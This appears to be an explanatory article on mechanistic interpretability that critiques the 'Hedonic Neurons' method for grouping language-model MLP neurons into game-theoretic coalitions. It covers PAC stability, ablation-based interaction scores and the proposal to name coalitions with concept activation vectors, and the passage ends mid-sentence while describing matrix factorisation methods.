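# Naming Groups of Neurons with Concept Activation Vectors

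## Neurons, activations and the proposal to name groups of neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Training sets the numbers inside those parts, so the parts come without labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two approaches. Some researchers break a network into components and try to work out what each one does. Others start from a concept that people already have, such as "past tense" or "striped", and look for the components that correspond to it.

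In *Hedonic Neurons*, first posted as a preprint in September 2025, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst describe a method for finding groups of neurons, which they call coalitions, that matter more together than apart. The method does not identify what each coalition is for. At the end of the paper, they suggest combining it with concept activation vectors (CAVs), which are directions in a network's activations that researchers learn from examples of a concept.

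### What a neuron computes

The networks here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each layer adds its output to the stream without overwriting anything, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately, and this block contains the neurons.

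In models of the LLaMA type the block computes

$$z_{up} = W_{up}h, \quad z_{gate} = W_{gate}h, \quad g = \mathrm{SiLU}(z_{gate}) \odot z_{up}, \quad h' = W_{down}\,g$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the block and each $W$ is a table of learned weights. The first two tables each turn $h$ into a vector with more entries. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $W_{down}$ turns the result back into a vector with as many entries as $h$, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

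One neuron is one entry of $g$. Its gate value and up value are each a dot product of $h$ with a set of the neuron's weights, and its activation is the SiLU of the gate value times the up value. If the up value is 0.5, a gate value of 3 gives an activation of about 1.43, while a gate value of −4 gives about −0.04, so the neuron is nearly off. The block multiplies the neuron's column of $W_{down}$ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. A neuron therefore always moves the stream along the same line, and the input affects only the distance and the sign.

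*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines the neuron for an older block without a gate and counts it as active when its activation is positive. In a gated block, the up value can be negative while the gate is wide open, so a large negative activation is as much a response as a large positive one. A researcher who looks only at the inputs with the highest activations will miss those that produce large negative activations.

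Some papers also call other units neurons. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) includes the filters of image networks. In a side experiment on handwritten digits, Chowdhury and colleagues treated the 256 entries of the residual stream as neurons.

The activations of all the neurons in a layer on one token form the layer's activation vector. These vectors are long, and in the language models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the coalitions of a single layer cover about 14,000 neurons. Each neuron also has fifty activations on a text of fifty tokens. To summarize them as one number, a researcher has to choose between the last token's activation, the average and the maximum.

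### Directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

In a layer with only two neurons, every input becomes a point on a plane, with one neuron's activation on each axis. If pictures of striped things land mostly towards the upper right and other pictures towards the lower left, an arrow from the other pictures to the striped ones can stand for "striped". The dot product of a new point with that arrow measures how strongly the layer represents the input as striped. The arrow can point in any direction, and a single neuron is the special case where it lies along an axis.

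The network's arithmetic gives a reason to expect such arrows. Gate values and up values are dot products with the stream, and every number that $W_{down}$ sends back to the stream is a dot product with the neurons' activations, so later layers receive a block's output only through weighted sums. The linear representation hypothesis applies this idea to concepts. As Sharkey and colleagues state it, adding two concepts' vectors represents the two concepts together, and the length of a concept's vector gives its intensity. The weak version covers some concepts and has decent support, for instance because simple linear classifiers often succeed in predicting concepts from activations. The strong version covers all concepts, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that it is false for some models.

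Researchers could name neurons one at a time if concepts lined up with the axes, but mostly they do not seem to. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf recount the best-known attempt to name individual neurons, in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then had a language model predict each neuron's activations from its description. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. A low score can also come from a poor description or a poor predictor, so this result is weaker evidence for polysemantic neurons than it looks. Some researchers now think neurons are less polysemantic than the field had assumed.

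Superposition is the usual explanation. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts to represent than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the extra concepts anyway, using directions that overlap slightly, and that this works because few concepts are present at once.

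Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only concept A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot product with A's direction is 1 and with each of the others −0.5, so discarding negative values recovers A exactly. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the dot product with each of their directions is 0.5, half what it should be. When all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and no concept can be detected. The scheme therefore works well only for rare concepts. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, since the first responds to all three concepts and the second to B and C.

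Sharkey and colleagues concede that it is unsettled whether superposition is literally true of large models or only a useful way to think about them. If it is even roughly right, a concept can be spread over several neurons, which is a reason to name groups. But the same neurons also help to carry other concepts, and the Hedonic Neurons method puts each neuron in exactly one coalition. Chowdhury and colleagues list this among their limitations.

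### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations. A researcher looking for past tense would collect a thousand sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, record the activations on each, fit the classifier, and test it on new sentences. The classifier's weights form a direction in activation space. A probe can also predict a quantity. Chowdhury and colleagues report probes for the "covered query term ratio", the share of a search query's words that occur in a passage. For the query "cheap flights Lisbon" and a passage with "flights" and "Lisbon" but no "cheap", the ratio is two thirds. The probes predicted the ratio better in the middle layers than in the early ones, which the researchers cite as support for studying layers 7 to 14.

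A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. With thousands of neurons to draw on, a probe can also fit an accidental regularity in its examples. Sharkey and colleagues count concept activation vectors as one kind of probe, so both concerns apply to them.

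Ablation tests whether neurons causally affect a model's output. The researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average or its value before fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task), and measures how the output changes. Suppose a model gives a pair of texts a similarity score of 0.76. Without neuron A the score is 0.70, without neuron B it is 0.72, and without both it is 0.50. The separate effects add up to 0.10, but the joint effect is 0.26, and the difference of 0.16 is the pair's synergy. Hedonic Neurons uses synergy to group neurons into coalitions. Ablation can establish that neurons matter to an output, but it reveals little about what information they carry. Setting activations to zero may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce, in which case some of the damage to the output comes from that unusual state.

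Activation patching comes closer to showing what neurons represent. The researcher runs the network on one input and overwrites some of its activations with those from a run on another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the two prompts are "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying some neurons' activations from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those neurons carry information that differs between the prompts. The choice of inputs determines what the test can detect, because overwriting information that both prompts share, such as that the answer is a city, changes nothing.

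### The proposal and what has become of it

The final section of Hedonic Neurons proposes future work on allowing coalitions to overlap, including attention, and reducing the compute needed for ablations. One sentence then addresses naming, suggesting that coupling the method with concept activation vectors "may also yield interpretable primitives aligned with human-understandable features". The paper gives no method or experiment for this and cites no work on concept activation vectors. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the sentence unchanged from the September 2025 preprint to the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

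They did, however, label their coalitions in a more limited way. They had fine-tuned three language models to score pairs of queries and passages. For each coalition they averaged the members' activations, correlated the average with every entry on a standard list of search-engine statistics, and kept the best match. They report the squared correlation (R²), the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Their best method reached 0.55 to 0.67, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 for ordinary clustering and 0.04 to 0.07 for random groups. Keeping the best match from a list raises the score of any group, but the random groups were scored the same way and still scored low. A more serious concern is that on two of the three tasks the models had been learning to output a statistic from the same list, so some match was likely. The third task, judging relevance, does not have this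 problem, and its figures were the highest.

The digit experiment used six shape templates in place of the list, including a bar at the top and a loop in the middle. The images that most strongly activated one coalition were overwhelmingly 0s and 8s, both of which contain a loop.

Concept activation vectors would loosen two restrictions in this procedure. They can be built from examples, without the formula that a statistic or template needs, so one could test for "medical advice" or "sarcasm". They also give each neuron its own weight and sign, instead of treating all members of a group alike as an average does. Two neurons that respond to a concept in opposite directions would therefore show up clearly in the vector, even though they would cancel in the average.

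A search of preprints and the open web in 2026 found nobody who has carried the proposal out, though it could have missed unpublished attempts. Several groups have worked close by:

- Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, go the other way. They start from a vector for a concept and use it to locate the neurons responsible for that concept.
- *ConceptTracer* (2026) is an interactive tool that matches predefined concepts to neurons, one neuron at a time.
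- *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies coalition games to attention heads (the parallel units of the attention part), to measure synergy and to choose which heads to remove.

The survey by Feldhus and Kopf also suggests this, since its table of methods for describing parts of language models has no entry for coalitions of neurons. The table covers neurons, attention heads, circuits, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active directions out of many.

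Naming groups of neurons with concept vectors requires a way to compare a vector with a group. A concept vector for a whole layer may have some 14,000 weights, while a group may have only two neurons. One could keep only the weights on the group's neurons, or fit a new vector to those neurons' activations alone, and the two methods may give different results. A vector from the residual stream does not have one weight per neuron, so $W_{down}$ has to be used to map between the residual stream and the neurons.

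Any such comparison will produce a best match for every coalition, including coalitions unrelated to any of the concepts on offer, so researchers need a way to tell whether they found a name or imposed it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) shows how hard this can be. The study used a sparse probe, which is limited to a few neurons, to find ones that predict when a model makes things up. The prediction worked, and suppressing these neurons shifted the model's accuracy more than suppressing random ones did. But the chosen neurons were representatives of larger correlated clusters, and no neuron was selected on all three question-answering datasets. The name "the hallucination neurons" would pass a prediction test and an ablation test, but it would wrongly imply that there is one definite set of such neurons.

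Lee and colleagues use the word "primitive" for concepts, as the pieces from which people can build more complex rules. Chowdhury and colleagues use it first for single neurons, which their framework does not break down further, and then, in the closing paragraph, for what a coalition might become with the help of concept vectors. In each case, a primitive is something people can use in an explanation without taking it apart again. This is a demanding standard for a coalition named "query-term coverage", because a person who knows only the name should be able to predict how the group will respond to a new query and passage, and how the model's score will change if someone removes the group.

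## What a neuron coalition is and how one is found

How meaningful a group's name can be depends on why its neurons are grouped together. Chowdhury and colleagues group neurons using an idea from game theory, the stable coalition. They treat the neurons of one layer as players, calculate how well each pair goes together, and look for a way to divide the layer so that few groups of neurons would fit together better as a separate coalition.

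### Hedonic games and stable partitions

In a hedonic game, players form groups and care only about who else is in their own group, as students might when forming study groups. Each player ranks all the groups that could contain them, and an outcome is a partition, which puts every player in exactly one group. Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, give the usual definition of stability. A group blocks a partition if all its members would rather be in that group than in their current one, and a partition is core-stable if no group blocks it.

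Some games have no stable partition. Suppose Ana prefers Ben to Chloe as a partner, Ben prefers Chloe to Ana, and Chloe prefers Ana to Ben. All three would rather work in a pair than alone or as a trio. Whichever pair forms, one member would rather work with the person left out, so no grouping is stable.

Even when a stable partition exists, finding it can require too much information. With five players, each one has 16 possible groups to rank. With 14,000 neurons, the number of groups containing any given neuron has more than 4,000 digits. Sliwinski and Zick (2017), in *Learning Hedonic Games*, studied what is possible when the preferences are unknown and only a sample of groups is available. They introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") stability. Given a fixed procedure for drawing groups at random, a partition is ε-PAC-stable if a group drawn that way blocks it with probability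 at most ε. The algorithm that looks for such a partition may fail with a small probability δ, because its sample may be unrepresentative.

Whether samples are enough to find a PAC-stable partition depends on the kind of game. Sliwinski and Zick show that if a player values a group by adding up a separate value for each member, samples are enough to learn the preferences but not to guarantee a PAC-stable partition. In a top-responsive game, a player judges a group only by the best subset of partners in it. Samples can then yield a PAC-stable partition even though they cannot reveal the full preferences. Chowdhury and colleagues chose a top-responsive game for this reason.

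One can stabilise a game without learning it. Jha and Zick explain this with a simpler problem, finding a high point of an unknown function. This doesn't require learning the function, because the highest point in a large sample will probably be higher than the next point drawn in the same way. The guarantee covers only points drawn in that way, and PAC stability has the same restriction. Jha and Zick also note that the resulting partition can contain groups that never appeared in the sample.

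Coalitions calculated for people can sometimes be checked against independently known groups. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) describes a study that fitted a hedonic game to voting records from the Israeli parliament and compared the stable coalitions with the actual parties. Neurons in a layer have no such known groups. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that neurons also have no preferences. When they write that a neuron prefers a group, they mean that its utility, a calculated number, is higher there. They defend the analogy by noting that training keeps changes that reduce the model's error, and they suggest that neurons useful only in combination survive training together. Their experiments do not test this explanation, which would require snapshots of the model during fine-tuning.

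### Two ways to score a pair

All the models in the study went through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small update to chosen weight matrices. The update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}AB^\top$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with $r$ columns each (here 8) and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. To ablate a neuron, Chowdhury and colleagues put its weights back to their values before LoRA. The neuron goes on working as it did in the original model. Their ablation therefore measures what fine-tuning changed about a neuron, and a neuron that was vital all along but did not change would score zero.

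Their cheaper pair score, orthogonal co-activation (OCA), involves no ablation:

$$\phi_{OCA}(i,j) = \bigl(1-|\cos(W_i,W_j)|\bigr)\,\rho(a_i,a_j)$$

$W_i$ is neuron $i$'s column of $W_{down}$, the direction in which it moves the residual stream, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations. The score is high when two neurons respond to the same inputs but move the stream in different directions. If the columns have a cosine of 0.1 and the activations correlate at 0.6, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost at right angles, so the first factor is probably close to 1 for most pairs, which would make OCA nearly equal to $\rho$.

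The second score, pairwise ablation synergy (PAS), is closer to the idea that neurons matter more together. It needs a number for the ablation to change. Chowdhury and colleagues copy the model's final scoring head, which consists of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and apply it to the residual stream straight after the layer they are studying. They call the result the layer-local logit. With $s$ for this score and $s_{-i}$ for the score without neuron $i$, the ICLR 2026 version defines

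$$\Delta_{ij} = s - s_{-i} - s_{-j} + s_{-ij}$$

and averages it over inputs. A layer of 14,000 neurons has about 98 million pairs, so they do not ablate each pair. They estimate $\Delta_{ij}$ from a second derivative, which measures how the effect of one activation on the score depends on the other, and multiply it by the amounts by which fine-tuning changed the two activations.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe a positive value as meaning that removing both neurons changes the score more than the separate removals added together. But when the removals lower the score in this way, the formula gives a negative value. In the earlier example, removing both neurons A and B lowered the score more than the separate removals combined, and the formula gives 0.76 − 0.70 − 0.72 + 0.50 = −0.16.

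The formula is still a sensible measure of cooperation. If two neurons are useless without each other, so that the score is 1 with both and 0 otherwise, the formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Removing either neuron lowers the score by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, which is less than the sum of the two separate drops. If the score is 1 as long as either neuron remains, the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Positive values therefore indicate neurons that depend on each other, and negative values indicate substitutes. This agrees with the labels "synergy" and "redundancy" that Chowdhury and colleagues use, but not with their description in terms of removal. "Interaction score" is a safer name for $\Delta_{ij}$, because synergy in the sense of extra damage from joint removal has the opposite sign.

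### From pair scores to coalitions

A neuron's utility in a group depends on its three highest pair scores with other members. Chowdhury and colleagues state this rule in three slightly different ways. Their pseudocode averages those three scores, or all of the neuron's pair scores if the group has fewer than three other members.

The algorithm that turns utilities into a partition is PAC-Top-Cover, which Chowdhury and colleagues take from Sliwinski and Zick. Five neurons with made-up pair scores are enough to show how it works:

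| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| E | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |

Suppose the algorithm samples five groups: {A,B,C}, {A,D}, {B,E}, {C,E} and {D,E}. For each neuron, it finds the sampled group in which that neuron has the highest utility and draws arrows from the neuron to the group's other members. A's utility is (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 in {A,B,C} and 0.4 in {A,D}, so arrows run from A to B and C. {A,B,C} is also the best group for B (0.5) and C (0.45), so arrows run both ways among all three. D's utility is 0.4 with A and 0.3 with E, so an arrow runs from D to A. E's utility is highest with D, so an arrow runs from E to D.

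The algorithm then looks for a set of neurons in which a path of arrows leads from every member to every other and no arrow leads out. The set {A,B,C} qualifies, but {D,E} does not, because its arrows lead outside the set. The algorithm outputs {A,B,C} as a coalition, removes its members and starts again with the remaining neurons. Only {D,E} is still usable, so arrows now run both ways between D and E, and they become the second coalition.

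The partition splits C and D, the best pair in the table at 0.9. Both would have a higher utility together, so {C,D} blocks the partition, but the algorithm never sampled that group. {A,B} also blocks it, because A and B would each have a utility of 0.6 without C. The other 24 possible groups of two or more neurons do not. If we pick a group size from 2 to 5 with equal probability and then pick the group's members at random, the probability of drawing a blocking group is 1/4 × 2/10 = 0.05. This is below 0.1, so the partition is still PAC-stable at ε = 0.1.

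The case of {A,B} also shows a gap in the appendix's proof, which assumes that an extra partner never lowers a neuron's utility. Adding C lowered the utility of both A and B because the rule takes an average. The assumption is true for a sum of the best three scores, which the proof uses, but not for the average in the pseudocode.

### What the stability guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues drew 800,000 candidate groups, choosing each group's size from 2 to 10 with equal probability and then its members at random. They set both ε and δ to 0.1, so if the theorem applies, the method has at least a 90 percent chance of returning a partition that a group drawn this way would block at most 10 percent of the time.

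This is a weak condition, since a group blocks only if all its members prefer it. Suppose each neuron independently has a 50 percent chance of preferring a random group to its own. A random group of $s$ neurons then blocks with probability $0.5^s$, which averages about 0.055 over sizes 2 to 10. Such a partition would pass at ε = 0.1, although its groups are no better for the neurons than random ones. The true figure would be higher, because both members of a pair share one score and so their preferences are not independent. Still, the guarantee does little to separate good partitions from mediocre ones.

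The sample also leaves out most pairs of neurons. A group of $s$ neurons contains $s(s-1)/2$ pairs, which averages 18.3 over sizes 2 to 10, so the 800,000 groups contain about 14.7 million pairs, counting repeats. A layer of 14,000 neurons has about 98 million different pairs. Allowing for repeats, the sample includes about 14 percent of them at least once. According to the appendix, 120,000 groups were enough in most settings, which would cover only about 2 percent of the pairs. The algorithm draws a new batch of groups when it runs out, so neurons that remain unassigned in later rounds are sampled with more of the other neurons.

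The rule about three best partners is affected more, because a neuron can only end up with its three best partners in the layer if all four neurons occur in the same sampled group. With 800,000 random groups, the chance of that is about one in 40 million for any given neuron. In practice, a neuron's "top three" are the best partners in the best of the few hundred groups that included it.

These figures assume uniform sampling, as in the main text. The appendix describes another sampler, which draws groups with probability proportional to the average utility of their members. It would find strong pairs far more often, and the guarantee would be more useful because it would concern high-scoring groups, which are the most likely to block. According to the section on experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues also kept only the 80,000 groups with the highest utility. This selection violates the theorem's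 assumption that groups are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

Whichever sampler is used, the guarantee applies only to the pair scores. It would hold even if those scores were random numbers, so it cannot be evidence that a coalition represents anything.

### What the experiments found

The evidence that coalitions matter to the network comes from experiments in which Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, applying LoRA only to the MLPs of layers 7 to 14. The training data were 500,000 pairs of queries and passages from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches. The three tasks were to output the covered query term ratio, to output the average frequency of the query's words in the passage divided by the passage's length, and to rank passages by relevance. The tests used queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, an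 evaluation series for search systems.

They compared their coalitions with random groups of matching sizes and with two kinds of clustering, which put neurons with similar activations together. K-means divides neurons among a fixed number of centres, and hierarchical clustering merges them step by step. They evaluated every grouping in several ways:

- They computed the average interaction score over the pairs in a group.
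- They computed a ratio, which divides the sum of those interaction scores by the sum of the members' separate effects.
- They ablated a single group and recorded how much worse the model performed.
- They averaged the activations in each group and used these averages in a linear regression to predict the task's target on the TREC queries.

The first two numeric columns below show averages over the nine results that Chowdhury and colleagues report (three models on three tasks), and the other columns show the ranges.

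| Grouping | Pair interaction | Ratio | Drop after ablating a group | Predictive R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.12 |
| K-means | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Hierarchical clustering | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Coalitions from OCA | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Coalitions from PAS | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.42–0.47 |

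Coalitions beat the baselines in every column, and those built from ablation scores do best. Chowdhury and colleagues report gains of 0.29 in pair interaction and 0.49 in the ratio, which their appendix shows are gains over k-means. K-means is the weakest baseline on both measures, although their conclusion describes the gains as being over the strongest. Against random groups, the margins are about 0.13 and 0.38. Even these smaller margins mainly confirm that the search worked, because a method that searches for pairs with high interaction scores should beat random groups on those scores.

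The ablation and prediction results are more independent of the method, since the algorithm does not optimise for them directly. Relevance is measured with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of a model's first ten results. Fine-tuning raised this score from 0.18 to about 0.75. Ablating one coalition in one of eight layers lowered it by 0.14 to 0.17, a quarter or more of the gain from fine-tuning.

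This seems implausible for a typical coalition. Each layer has about 500 coalitions with more than one member, which together cover about 14,000 neurons, an average of 28 each. Ablating random groups of the same sizes, drawn from the same neurons, causes a drop of only 0.01 to 0.02. Either coalitions have very strong joint effects, or the reported drop comes from the most important ones. Chowdhury and colleagues give averages over three random seeds but do not state which coalitions they ablated. Their formula for the drop also uses the same symbol as the layer-local score, so it is unclear whether they measured the damage at the end of the model or straight after the layer.

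For the other two tasks, the drop is measured as a rise in mean squared error, so its significance depends on the model's original error. The appendix lists an error of 0.05 for Pythia on the covered query term ratio and 10.94 for Mistral. The reported rise of 0.14 nearly quadruples Pythia's error, while the rise of 0.13 adds about one percent to Mistral's. An error of 10.94 is strange for a quantity between 0 and 1, because it means the model typically misses by about 3.3. These errors come from models trained on 0.3 of the data, whereas the main text describes three full passes, so the models in the coalition experiments may have been better.

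Each layer has one coalition of more than 150 neurons and about 100 coalitions of two. The other 400 or so must average about 34 neurons, although no sampled group had more than 10. Most coalitions are therefore chains of overlapping choices that the algorithm joined without ever evaluating the whole coalition. A coalition of 34 neurons has 561 pairs, but with three arrows per neuron, at most 102 of them can be linked directly. The other pairs are in the same coalition only because other neurons connect them.

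### Whether the ablation score can detect synergy

If one follows the definitions of Chowdhury and colleagues exactly as written, the interaction score of every pair is zero, a consequence they do not discuss.

The layer-local score is linear in the residual stream. The stream after the layer is the incoming vector $h$ plus each neuron's activation $g_k$ times its column $d_k$ of $W_{down}$, so

$$s = w\cdot h + b + \sum_k g_k\,(w\cdot d_k)$$

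Each neuron adds one term of its own. All neurons in the layer read the same $h$, and neuron $i$'s activation depends only on $h$ and its own weights. Putting neuron $i$ back to its earlier weights therefore changes only its own term, by some amount $t_i$, and has no effect on neuron $j$. The four scores in the formula are $s$, $s-t_i$, $s-t_j$ and $s-t_i-t_j$, which gives

$$\Delta_{ij} = s-(s-t_i)-(s-t_j)+(s-t_i-t_j)=0$$

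for every pair and every input. In the earlier example, where removing A cost 0.06 and removing B cost 0.04, a linear score without both would have to be 0.66. It could not be 0.50. The estimate from second derivatives is also zero, because a linear function has no second derivative. The multiplication of gate and up values does not help, since it happens inside each neuron and not between neurons.

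If all the scores were zero, PAC-Top-Cover's tie-breaking rule, which favours neurons with lower index numbers, would alone decide the groups. The reported scores are not zero, so the computation must have included something the text leaves out.

Normalisation could produce such interactions. Many transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before the final head, and Chowdhury and colleagues mention such a step for their small digit network, though not for the language models. Each neuron's effect then depends on the others, because they all change the length of the vector. Suppose the stream has two entries and the score is the first entry divided by the vector's length. With both neurons the stream is (3, 4), and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Neuron A adds (3, 0) and neuron B adds (0, 1). Without A the score is 0, without B it is 3/√18 = 0.71, and without both it is 0. The interaction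 score is 0.6 − 0 − 0.71 + 0 = −0.11. B adds nothing to the first entry, but it still interacts with A because it makes the vector longer. Such an interaction would be real, but it would be poor evidence that the two neurons compute something together.

Normalisation alone probably doesn't explain the size of the reported values. The interaction it creates between two neurons is roughly one neuron's effect multiplied by the fractional change the other makes to the stream's length, and one neuron among 14,000 changes that length very little. But the reported ratio of 0.85 means the interactions within a coalition are nearly as large as the separate effects of its members.

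Other steps could also have made the score nonlinear. The appendix describes the relevance model as producing a score between 0 and 1, which suggests a squashing function after the linear head. The researchers may also have measured the score at the end of the network, after later layers had processed the neurons' outputs. Neurons can cooperate there, because a gate in the next layer may stay shut when either neuron acts alone and open when both push in the same direction. Chowdhury and colleagues place their measurement directly after the layer to catch coalitions where they form, but at that point the neurons' outputs have only been added together.

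The reported values are also hard to reconcile. The average pair interaction and the ratio have the same sum of interactions in the numerator, so for a single group they can have different signs only if the separate effects of its members add up to a negative number. K-means groups average −0.18 on the first measure and 0.35 on the second, and random groups average about zero and 0.48. Averaging over groups of different sizes can produce such mismatches, but these are large. The scale is puzzling too. A coalition of 28 neurons has 378 pairs, and at 0.13 each their interactions add up to about 49, while Chowdhury and colleagues give 0.76 as an example of a model's score. They must have rescaled the scores, unless small coalitions dominate the average. The scoring code in the paper's repository would be the place to check how.

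The derivation does not undermine the results from OCA, which does not use the layer-local score and whose coalitions also beat clustering on ablation and prediction. The coalitions from PAS did better still, so whatever the researchers computed for PAS contained useful information about which neurons belong together, but it is unclear whether that information is synergy. Until someone repeats the scoring with every step written down, it is safer to treat a coalition as a group of neurons with a large combined effect on the output than as a synergistic group.

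### Coalitions from one layer to the next

Chowdhury and colleagues also asked whether coalitions continue from layer to layer. For each pair of coalitions in neighbouring layers, they estimated how strongly the earlier one feeds the later one from the size of the later neurons' weights for reading the stream and the typical size of the stream's entries. They then matched coalitions across layers and computed what share of the earlier coalition's output went to its match and what share of the match's input came from the earlier coalition. They counted a coalition as persisting if both shares were high and as vanishing if both were low. A low output share and a high input share counted as a split, and the reverse as a merger.

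In most transitions, 60 to 75 percent of coalitions vanished at the next layer. Between 17 and 51 percent split, at most 12 percent persisted, and coalitions almost never merged. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the MLPs in these layers mostly filter and refine features instead of combining them.

"Vanished" overstates what Chowdhury and colleagues measured. They set the threshold for a high share at 0.7 and for a low share at 0.1. If a coalition's output spread evenly over the 500 coalitions of the next layer, each would receive 0.2 percent, so almost any group would be expected to have a low share of output. They don't report transitions for random groups, which would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the thresholds. Shares between 0.1 and 0.7 fit none of their four categories, yet the percentages in each row add up to 100. The measure also covers only the next layer,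 although much later layers can still read a coalition's output from the residual stream. They call the analysis exploratory for this reason.

The Pythia figures also need checking. In all 21 rows of the table (seven transitions for each of three tasks), the Pythia percentage is within one percentage point of the average of the Mistral and LLaMA percentages. For example, in the first transition on the covered query term ratio, 59.0 percent of Mistral's coalitions and 61.4 percent of LLaMA's vanished. The average is 60.2, and the Pythia figure is 60.3. A third model measured separately would be very unlikely to follow the average of the other two so closely, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not explain the match, so the table is best read as evidence about Mistral and LLaMA only.

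If most coalitions last for only one layer, a coalition named in layer 8 will usually have no counterpart in layer 9, so researchers would have to name each layer's coalitions separately.

### Groups that the method cannot find

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their coalitions cannot overlap, their scores cover only pairs, and their method ignores attention heads.

They propose using fractional hedonic games to allow overlapping coalitions. In the standard version, a player values a group by the average value of its members, but the outcome is still a partition, so the change alone would not let a neuron belong to two coalitions. Sliwinski and Zick also found that samples cannot guarantee a PAC-stable partition in fractional hedonic games. With this extension, the method might therefore lose the guarantee that motivated it.

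Because the method scores only pairs of neurons, it misses some groups completely. For example, if the model's output suffers only when three particular neurons are all removed, every pair score among them is zero. The method then has no reason to group them, even though the network depends on the trio. Scoring larger groups would take a lot of computation. Pairs alone require about 98 million scores per layer, and building the coalitions from the PAS scores took 280 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 90 minutes for OCA.

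Leaving out attention matters especially for the tasks in this study. To tell whether a passage contains a word from the query, a model has to combine information from different tokens, and in a transformer only attention does that. MLP neurons can only process the result of the comparison, so a coalition named "query-term coverage" might carry a result that was computed elsewhere.

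## Other ways of grouping neurons, and the single neuron as a rival unit

Papers use similar words for different groupings of neurons. A "neuron group" may consist of neurons with similar activations, neurons that a factorisation combines with weights, neurons that influence the same neuron in the next layer, or neurons that matter to one particular output. Confusing these with coalitions leads to mistakes about names, because some methods supply a name and others leave naming to the researcher.

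| Grouping | What decides membership | Can a neuron be in several groups? | Does a name come with the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | High pair scores with a few other members | No | No |
| Activation cluster | Similar activations across inputs | Not in the usual methods | No |
| Factorised feature | A large weight in a recurring pattern of activation | Yes | Nearly: each feature comes with the texts that activate it |
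| Functional-interaction group | Influence on a neuron in the next layer, then a response to similar image patches | Yes | Yes, from a language model that looks at the patches |
| Circuit | A large effect on one chosen output | Yes, in the circuits of different tasks | Only the name of the task |

### Clusters of neurons with similar activations

Chowdhury and colleagues used two kinds of clustering as baselines, and both assign each neuron to exactly one cluster. To name a cluster, a researcher has to look at the inputs that activate it and think of a name.

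Similarity between activations is a poor guide to whether neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons respond to the same passages, and either one is enough to raise the model's score. Clustering puts them together, although the model can do without one of them. Now suppose two neurons respond to unrelated properties of a passage, and a neuron in a later layer responds only when both are active. Their activations may be uncorrelated over the whole dataset, so clustering could separate them despite their joint effect on the later neuron. Chowdhury and colleagues object that clustering groups neurons by statistical proximity and ignores how they interact, and they want coalitions to account for those interactions.

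### Features from semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe a method that gives each neuron in a group its own weight. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026) later published the work at ACL, a conference on language processing, as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. The method records the activations of one layer in a table $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

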